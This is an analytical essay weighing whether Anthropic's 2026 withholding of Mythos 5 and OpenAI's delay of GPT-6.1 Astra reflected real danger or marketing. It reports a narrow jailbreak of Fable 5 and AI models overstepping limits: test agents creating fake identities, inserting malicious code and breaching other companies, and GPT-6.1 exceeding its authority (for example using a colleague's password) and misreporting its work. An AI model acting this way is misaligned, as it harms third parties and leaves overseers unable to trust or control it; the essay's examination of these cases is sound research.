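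A critic could reply that Anthropic benefited from both approaches, because it had a frightening model to talk about during the May fundraising and then a product whose sales would appear in the accounts before the IPO. But critics could have made some form of this accusation whatever the timing, or nearly so. They could have seen a longer delay as an attempt to keep up the suspense, or taken an earlier release as proof that the warning had been a stunt.

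In its prospectus, Anthropic could also have presented caution as a selling point, but Mowshowitz thinks it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, lawyers edit such documents heavily, and a company may speak differently to journalists than to the financial regulator.

The critics' third step is unproven in this case. Anthropic had a financial motive and an obvious opportunity, but no public message or document shows that it planned the restriction, or even the style of the announcement, with investors in mind.

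### Ties with large customers

Glasswing also gave Anthropic a good reason to work closely with the companies it most needed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that in 2023 Anthropic made 11% of its sales through cloud services run by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that this share had grown to 48% by the first half of 2026. All three companies were Glasswing launch partners. They bill customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass on the rest.

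The cloud companies among the launch partners supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and Amazon holds about 9% of the company. Broadcom, which backs some of Anthropic's debt, was another launch partner. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the cloud companies as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once. Early access to a powerful model was a valuable favour to such companies.

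Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, told Fortune that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who help decide which technology their companies buy. A security chief who had spent months using Mythos to repair important systems might well recommend Claude for other work. Nolan calls Glasswing both a responsible safety initiative and good brand-building, which is plausible.

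The list of partners doesn't show which purpose mattered more. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft run a large share of the world's software, so anyone who wanted to protect it would have invited them even if none had been a customer. The Linux Foundation, whose software runs on most of the world's servers, would bring Anthropic little revenue. Anthropic also let maintainers of open-source software apply for access, although many of them could not have afforded its prices.

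The less famous participants would provide better evidence. If Anthropic had turned away organisations with vulnerable but important systems while accepting large customers with little software of their own, commercial ties would seem to have decided who got access. The June expansion to organisations in more than 15 countries is consistent with a defensive purpose, but it would also have introduced Anthropic to new customers abroad.

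Commercial ties, unlike fundraising, would give Anthropic a reason to restrict access but almost none to issue a loud warning. Its partners had the model and could see what it did, so Anthropic could please them without frightening the public. Those ties could have influenced investors later by raising sales, as most successful products do.

### The order that took both models offline

The US government used export controls to ban foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online.

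The letter gave no details of the danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic they acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The officials evidently feared that users could reach the abilities Anthropic had kept from the public.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

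Anthropic based its defence on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets a forbidden answer in a specific situation, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. The company, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't think anyone could yet prevent every narrow one, and argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

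Anthropic later announced that it had restored Mythos 5, with official approval, to a group of American organisations. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) confirms that the government eventually lifted the restrictions on both models and that Anthropic put the models back into service. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could happen again and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

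Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, accused it of describing its product "as a munition in every press release" until a government believed it. On this view, Anthropic had used the danger to market its product and had given officials the legal argument for a ban.

Girnus is probably right that the warnings made the order easier to justify. Officials would have had little reason to worry about a weakness in Fable's safeguards if Anthropic hadn't publicly warned that the model behind them was dangerous. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, those flaws alone can't explain why the government treated the two companies differently.

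But hostility towards Anthropic could explain the difference too. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme view of national security. Even Marcus, who had mocked the warnings about Mythos, thought the order made little sense.

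The order shows that a developer that warns about its best product can lose it within hours. This makes Anthropic's warning more believable only to the extent that the company foresaw the risk. In April it knew the administration was hostile, yet it was discussing the model's offensive abilities with officials. It also publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. If Anthropic wanted only publicity, this was a reckless subject to choose, since it could have advertised Mythos's exceptional programming ability instead.

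Anthropic may have misjudged the danger to itself, since the order astonished people in the industry. Someone who shares David Sacks's view that the company uses fear to win favourable regulation could also say that it wanted the government's attention but got the wrong kind. In either case, the company didn't plan for the harm it suffered, so that harm is little evidence of whether it was sincere in April.

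The dispute also gave Anthropic a reason to describe its technology more modestly. In April it had warned that the spread of AI hacking abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In June it argued that Fable's safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already on the market. The two statements are consistent, because the first was about hacking abilities without safeguards. But Anthropic shifted its emphasis from the danger to the safeguards when it went from withholding a model to selling one, so readers had good reason to want independent evidence.

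### What Anthropic's records could settle

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 while offering the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5, so a lack of chips can't be the only reason for the restriction. Anthropic also put Fable on sale months before the IPO, which is strong evidence against the idea that it withheld Mythos to keep investors in suspense until then.

A combination of motives fits the evidence better than any single one. Anthropic could have feared misuse, lacked the chips for a large launch, and welcomed the chance to help important customers. It could also have written a dramatic announcement partly because it knew investors would see it. Fear of misuse explains more of the details than any other motive, especially why Anthropic treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently. But the evidence available to outsiders doesn't show whether that fear alone would have led Anthropic to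 withhold the model in April.

Anthropic's internal records could help to answer that:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Launch plans from before the March leak | Whether Anthropic had planned a general release, and why it changed its mind |
| Forecasts of chips and demand for April to June | Whether it could have served Mythos to paying customers |
| Tests of the safeguards from April to June | Whether they improved enough to justify releasing Fable |
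| Notes on who should join Glasswing | Whether staff ranked organisations by the importance of their software or by their spending |
| Drafts of the announcement, with comments | Whether anyone made the danger sound worse, and for which readers |
| Messages to bankers and investors in April and May | Whether Anthropic used the restriction to argue for a higher price |

A message to investors about Mythos wouldn't prove much by itself, because any company raising $65 billion would mention its best model. A plan to delay Mythos until the round had closed, even though its safeguards already worked, would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic withheld it for financial reasons.

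The board's minutes might well mention both safety and money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people it affects, so directors would have been doing their job if they discussed the cost of a delay. The minutes would be more useful if they recorded what the directors would have done if Anthropic had had twice as many chips, or if Fable's safeguards had been ready in April.

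The safeguard tests may be the most informative of these records, because Anthropic cited the safeguards as its reason for ending the delay. The nine-week delay had a clear purpose if the safeguards blocked far more attacks in June than in April, but Anthropic would need another explanation if they already worked as well in April.

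## Whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said

Whether Mythos was dangerous is easier to judge than why Anthropic withheld it, which may stay unclear until the company's records become public. In April 2026 nearly all the evidence about the danger came from Anthropic. By November there were also government tests, reviews of more than a thousand reported flaws, and a statistical study of the companies that had access.

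### What outsiders could check in April

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was very good at finding zero-days (software flaws that the software's makers don't know about) and at exploiting flaws (turning them into working attacks). People often confuse these two abilities. Attackers need both, while defenders mostly need the first.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave technical details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, and outsiders could check only a small part of what they reported.

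| Claim on 7 April | Could outsiders check it that month? |
|---|---|
| Mythos found old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | They could confirm the flaws, but not that Mythos found them without help |
| It found thousands of other serious flaws | No, because over 99% of its finds were still unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details secret |
| It built working attacks on Firefox 181 times in a test where Opus 4.6 had managed two | Only if they had access to Mythos |
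| Security experts agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports | No, because Anthropic hired the experts and did not publish the reports |
| Anthropic engineers with no security training obtained working attacks overnight | No |

Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each report behind Anthropic's cryptographic fingerprints within 135 days of alerting the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

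Carlini and colleagues also reported less dramatic results. They thought attackers would struggle to use the flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and Mythos had failed to build a working attack from another flaw they described. The price was arguably more worrying, because many criminal groups could have afforded the same searches if they had access to the model. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

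### Two objections from security experts

Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about the missing false-positive rate was largely fair. Carlini and colleagues reported that they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, where an automatic tool confirms whether a memory error is real. But no such tool can confirm many other kinds of flaw, such as a program that fails to check who is allowed to do something. In April, Anthropic gave neither a rate for those flaws nor an overall rate.

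The security specialist Jameison O'Reilly objected that real intruders seldom need an unknown flaw, because they can often use a stolen password or a known flaw that the victim hasn't fixed. Anthropic's own researchers later made a similar point in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), writing that known flaws cause a large share of real harm because many users are slow to install fixes.

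O'Reilly's objection makes the thousands of zero-days less alarming, but it doesn't apply to Mythos's ability to exploit flaws. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. A model that is good at exploiting flaws could help them attack before most users have installed the fix. So Mythos might have been dangerous even if it had never found a new flaw.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

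The security company Aisle tested whether small, cheap models could spot the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company copied out the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did, and asked eight models to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. They did worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which only one of the eight explained fully.

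Aisle had already done the searching for these models, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos whole programs and left it to assess which files were most likely to contain flaws.

A reader also pointed out that one of Aisle's models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Aisle then gave six models the old and the repaired function, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them with serious flaws, a model with those error rates would flag all ten and about 6,660 sound functions. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on a recently repaired function, but people would still have a lot of checking to do.

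Fort accepts that the tests don't show that cheap models can find and exploit such flaws on their own, but argues that a well-designed system can choose which code a cheap model checks and filter out its mistakes. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, describes running five public models eight times each on the files containing the flaws. The company notes that a model that needs ten attempts is still worth using if each attempt costs a tenth as much.

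Aisle's *System Over Model* went further and said the company's system could find real flaws by scanning an entire codebase without hints about where to look. It also reported that small models had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw this way. The security blogger clearbluejar tried to reproduce the FreeBSD result and noticed that Aisle had not stated how much code each model searched. The system at first seemed to miss the flaw with both models tested on a whole section of FreeBSD, although the blogger later revised the explanation for this.

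### Tests by people outside Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests on Mythos soon after the announcement. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This test bears more directly on O'Reilly's objection than a count of zero-days does, because it covers a whole intrusion.

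The simulated network had no staff defending it, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos did better in May. It took over the same network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unbeaten network in three of ten.

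Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many tests, and that its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the best models.

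Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. It found that the stronger version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic therefore seems to have had a real lead in exploiting flaws, but rivals could close it within months, much as Anthropic had warned.

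The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Companies disclosed far more flaws after Glasswing began, but they were also spending far more to find them, partly with Anthropic's free credits. Epoch AI cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### How many flaws were real, and how many had repairs

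Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided some of the best early evidence. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic, but its engineers are unlikely to have made 271 fixes to their own browser to help another company's publicity.

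The comparison doesn't show that Mythos was 12 times as good as Opus 4.6, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla also said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That doesn't make the flaws much less dangerous, because elite researchers are scarce and attackers with Mythos would not have needed to hire any.

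On 22 May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It didn't say how many of these anyone had confirmed or repaired. It gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos reported | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
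| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (91%) |
| Flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62%) |

Most of the checkers worked for six outside security companies. They found that only about 9% of the serious flaws Mythos reported did not exist, which partly answers Khlaaf. But one of Anthropic's April claims now looks too optimistic. Anthropic had said that experts agreed exactly with Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time, but by May they had confirmed only 62% of its high and critical ratings. The first 198 reports may have covered clearer cases, because Anthropic sent the most severe flaws for review first.

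Maintainers had fixed few of the flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, including some that nobody had checked, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them (14%). When less serious flaws are included, the share falls to 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic said that most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

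In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a well-known security expert, found the low number of repairs strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He went further than Epoch AI, which thought the question was open. But Schneier was right that the public couldn't inspect most of the evidence.

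### What changed at the companies with access

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London measured how Mythos affected the companies that had it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published in November 2026, covers 13 Glasswing firms: the launch partners, Anthropic and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025.

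The study counts the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month, from six months before Glasswing began to six months after. In simplified form, the calculation is:

**log(1 + flaws) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access to Mythos**

The month's effect covers anything that changed disclosures by the same percentage at all the firms, so β measures the extra growth in disclosures at firms with Mythos. This assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. Mosk's main estimate of β is 0.784, which means that access to Mythos multiplied the number of flaws a firm disclosed by about 2.2 (e^0.784).

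Chinese firms also couldn't use Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so some of the increase might have come from that older model. When Mosk allowed for this, the estimate for Mythos fell to 0.486.

| Comparison | Estimate | Increase in disclosed flaws | Extra flaws per firm each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Chinese firms | 0.784 | About 120% | About 36 |
| With Chinese firms, allowing for Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | About 63% | About 19 |
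| With 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | 0.339 | About 40% | About 12 |

Before Glasswing, the average participant disclosed 29 flaws a month. The adjusted estimate of the increase is imprecise, with a plausible range of 3% to about 160%. It may also be too low, because any increase in March is attributed to Opus 4.6, even though Glasswing firms were already using Mythos that month. In another version, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, adjusting for Opus 4.6 lowers the estimated increase only from about 210% to 180%.

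The extra flaws weren't mostly trivial. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, and firms repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The increase came almost entirely from flaws that had been on record for less than three months, so firms publishing old reports explains little of it.

Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, mainly because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly compared with the number at the large non-Chinese firms.

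This is good evidence that Mythos helped defenders, but only indirect evidence about how dangerous it was, because attackers didn't have the model.

### How long a head start defenders needed

Even if Mythos was dangerous, Anthropic had to decide how long defenders should have it to themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) treats this decision as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it.

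The defender and the attacker then race for up to 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and publish it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or can work backwards from the published repair. Each player attempts one step a week, and a better model makes success more likely.

The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, which depends on how many users are still unprotected. The developer cares about the defender's losses but also about its own cost of waiting:

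**developer's payoff = defender's welfare − weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld**

The paper's estimated success rates show why a head start helps. For a single flaw, and ignoring attacks that use the published repair, they imply these average times:

| Who has Mythos | Attacker has a working attack | Defender publishes a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
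| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both the attacker and the defender have Mythos, the attacker gains more because it has fewer steps to complete. If only the defender has it, the defender usually repairs the flaw before the attacker can exploit it. The developer's best choice is to give the defender 12 weeks of exclusive access when there is one flaw and 24 weeks when there are two.

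Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days, less than half the longer period. Users would also have needed about that long to install a repair published the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and most repairs were published later. Anthropic released Fable 5 18 days after writing, on 22 May, that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such models.

However, the 168 days apply to a release that gives attackers the model's full abilities, and the public got only Fable. If Fable's safeguards worked, defenders kept their advantage well after the 168 days ended on 22 September. If the safeguards failed, the paper suggests that Anthropic released Fable too early. The partners also had early access, so their actual head start was longer than 63 days.

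Landolt and colleagues caution that their model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration. They had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so they chose a figure. GPT-5.1, playing five experts, estimated the success rates from published test results. Their model also leaves out competition between developers, although a publicly available rival such as GPT-5.5 would shorten the defenders' lead. Their broader finding, that some head start is better than none, held in 95% of the simulations of Mythos's release that varied the success rates.

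### Whom the restriction delayed

Giving defenders a head start helps less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a government or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program probably can't do any of these. Withholding a model could therefore delay some defenders for longer than the most capable attackers.

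In the main example, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and that ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers would have one, but only 50% of the defenders. An immediate release would give the model to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. Less skilled criminals, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute, would gain the most from a release.

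Mythos seems to have been hard to replace at first. Mosk cites a US government test of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June, scored 21.4. The restriction therefore probably delayed attackers who relied on Chinese models. Some independent researchers, who also had no access, switched from looking for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software to looking in other companies' products, where they didn't have to compete with Mythos.

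Commey adds that a head start helps only if the chosen defenders protect themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders needed three months on average, then using Commey's figure for attackers, a defender would have a 46% chance of finishing in time with a 63-day head start and a 73% chance with a 168-day one. Overworked open-source maintainers might well need longer than three months.

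### How much of the danger was real

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws much more firmly than its claim about finding them. Attackers could plausibly have done serious damage with an unrestricted Mythos, although no one tested this in the real world.

It is now very hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, because Mythos took over AISI's simulated network and found 271 flaws for Mozilla to repair. Anthropic may still have exaggerated some things, such as the severity ratings.

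None of this shows whether Anthropic also used the danger for publicity. A company that wants to impress investors would prefer a real danger to an invented one, because outside tests will support its story. Defenders needed to know that they should repair their software faster. The story about untrained engineers obtaining attacks overnight was less useful to them, though it showed how little skill an attacker might need. That story could also have impressed investors.

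## Evidence that developers mean their warnings

Several founders of AI developers were worried long before they had anything to sell, and they sound about as alarmed in the private messages that have since come out as in their public statements. If they had invented their fears to raise money, they would probably have started warning people when they needed the money, and they would have sounded calmer in private. Critics can reply that the same worries helped to raise money from the start.

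### Warnings from before the products

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence by arguing that people should prepare for such machines in advance to avoid disaster. He co-founded DeepMind two years later. In 2011, when DeepMind had no product, a member of the forum LessWrong asked him how likely humans were to die out within a year of somebody building human-level AI. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

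In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei dates a similar concern to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. In 2016 he and five colleagues also published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is about accidents and not extinction. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

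Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' private messages public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building powerful AI, because somebody unscrupulous could use it to build an unsafe version. He made this argument three years before OpenAI used it to delay the release of GPT-2.

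In the same email, however, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. So at least one founder was willing to take a public position on openness partly for business reasons. Greg Brockman, another founder, wondered in a 2017 diary entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders evidently thought about both danger and money. But in the known messages, nobody proposes sounding more frightened than they were.

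The critics' best reply is that these beliefs attracted money before there were products. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference run by an institute that worried about superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who funds research on AI risk, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Musk gave money to OpenAI largely because he feared what Google might build. Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

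The early warnings therefore did have financial value. But Tallinn and Musk were already afraid, and they paid because they hoped to make AI safer. The critics' argument about Mythos depends on a different claim, that a warning makes ordinary investors expect larger profits. The early record makes it very unlikely that the founders invented the danger in general. It fits much better with Ben Thompson's view that people sincerely believe things that also suit their business. It is weak evidence of whether the founders described a particular model accurately ten years later.

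The companies' research also indicates what they cared about. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways to train models with human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Another 24% were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which had less obvious commercial value. None were on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

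This looks like sincere interest that commercial incentives have steered. The count leaves out unpublished work, though, and gives a minor paper as much weight as a major one. Delaney and colleagues also point out that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract staff and customers, and that companies founded to reduce risk may care more about profit as more money is at stake.

### People with less to sell

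Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did some of the research on which modern AI depends, and both warn that people could lose control of it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Bengio is a professor in Montreal and has raised about $30 million in donations for LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. Donors presumably give more when they are worried, which gives Bengio an incentive to warn them, but it is small compared with a share of a trillion-dollar company.

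Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio needs investors to buy Anthropic's shares, so it is hard to explain their fears about AI as advertising. They could still be wrong, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks they are. Their warnings are mostly about where AI is heading, so they support the developers' general worries more than any decision to withhold a model.

Departing staff know more about the models than outsiders do, and are sometimes willing to give up money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise not to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the public found out, and he kept the shares. His refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than an executive's interview, because he expected it to make him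 poorer.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). A day earlier, another researcher, surnamed Marks, gave a less hostile account, also in Fortune (2026). Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the people who issue the warnings privately take the danger seriously.

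By contrast, in the Axios report of 24 November, which drew on more than two dozen sources, several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. Both accounts could be true if senior researchers worry more than executives do, or if executives worry but keep going anyway.

The sources worried about models that hid their reasoning. They also worried about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because it teaches the model to get around safety rules when doing so raises its score. Some thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

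Critics can reasonably object that many employees hold shares, and that a report that two companies have models "far more powerful" than any outsiders can use is also good advertising for those companies. They can also object that readers can't check what anonymous sources say about models readers can't see.

The objection about shares assumes that alarm raises the share price, which is what the critics are trying to show. If alarm leads to regulation or a halt in training, employees with shares have a good reason to keep quiet. The sources also accused their own bosses of recklessness, which would be strange in a planned leak, so they were more likely trying to put pressure on management. Some employees have criticised the industry under their own names. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of a petition that the relentless pace pressured laboratories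 to cut corners on safety.

The objection about advertising is harder to dismiss, because a sincere employee can advertise a model by accident. Mills also describes a commercial version of what some of the sources wanted, a proposal for companies to keep their best models internal and sell products made with them. A developer might like this even if it weren't worried about safety, since rivals and customers would never get direct access to its best technology.

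The staff's concern had also grown after real accidents, which few companies would choose as advertising. One source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, had changed how people at the laboratories thought about building larger models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, most of them involving Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

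### A delay that admitted a defect

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal's original report, cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

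Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and preventing what OpenAI calls laziness. Suppose a user asks a model to update a sales report, and it can't open one of the files. A lazy model gives up, while one trained to be persistent might find and use a colleague's password. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI thought it had become too willing to exceed its authority.

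This delay fits the marketing account less well than Anthropic's decision about Mythos does:

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for withholding it | It was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work |
| Would customers want this trait? | Many would, for defence | No |
| How the developer presented the decision | A long announcement with technical results and famous partners | A short statement from a safety manager |
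| Access for selected customers | About 50 organisations at first | None announced |
| What the public got later | A version with safeguards after 63 days | A new version after 50 days |

OpenAI's warning about a model that ignores instructions and then lies about it seems unlikely to have been meant to attract investors, because customers won't pay extra for that behavior. A warning about a model that is very good at breaking into software would have been more flattering, since a security company might pay extra for that skill.

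In August, OpenAI delayed its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions that OpenAI gave Axios the news first. The August delay therefore looks much more like the Mythos one, and critics have a better case against it.

GPT-6.1 could still have impressed some people. Jain mentioned that the model was more persistent, and a reader might take deception as a sign of intelligence. OpenAI also had good reason to look responsible that week. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* lists the company's recent embarrassments, including agents breaching an Australian health statistics site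 and leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons for the delay. It would have faced angry customers and perhaps lawsuits if it had knowingly sold a model that exceeded its authority. It also lost little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* notes that OpenAI still released the 6.1 version of Sol, its less expensive model, at its developer conference that week. Customers would have wondered where the matching Astra was, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent.

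If GPT-6.1 Astra would have increased sales by 2%, the delay cost OpenAI roughly $0.1 billion, since its revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, or $5.4 billion over 50 days. Its existing owners would have gained about as much if the delay had raised the price of the $11 billion of shares it sold in November by 1%. The sacrifice was therefore too small to prove that OpenAI was sincere. The reason it gave is better evidence, because admitting that a product misbehaves is an unlikely way to raise the share price.

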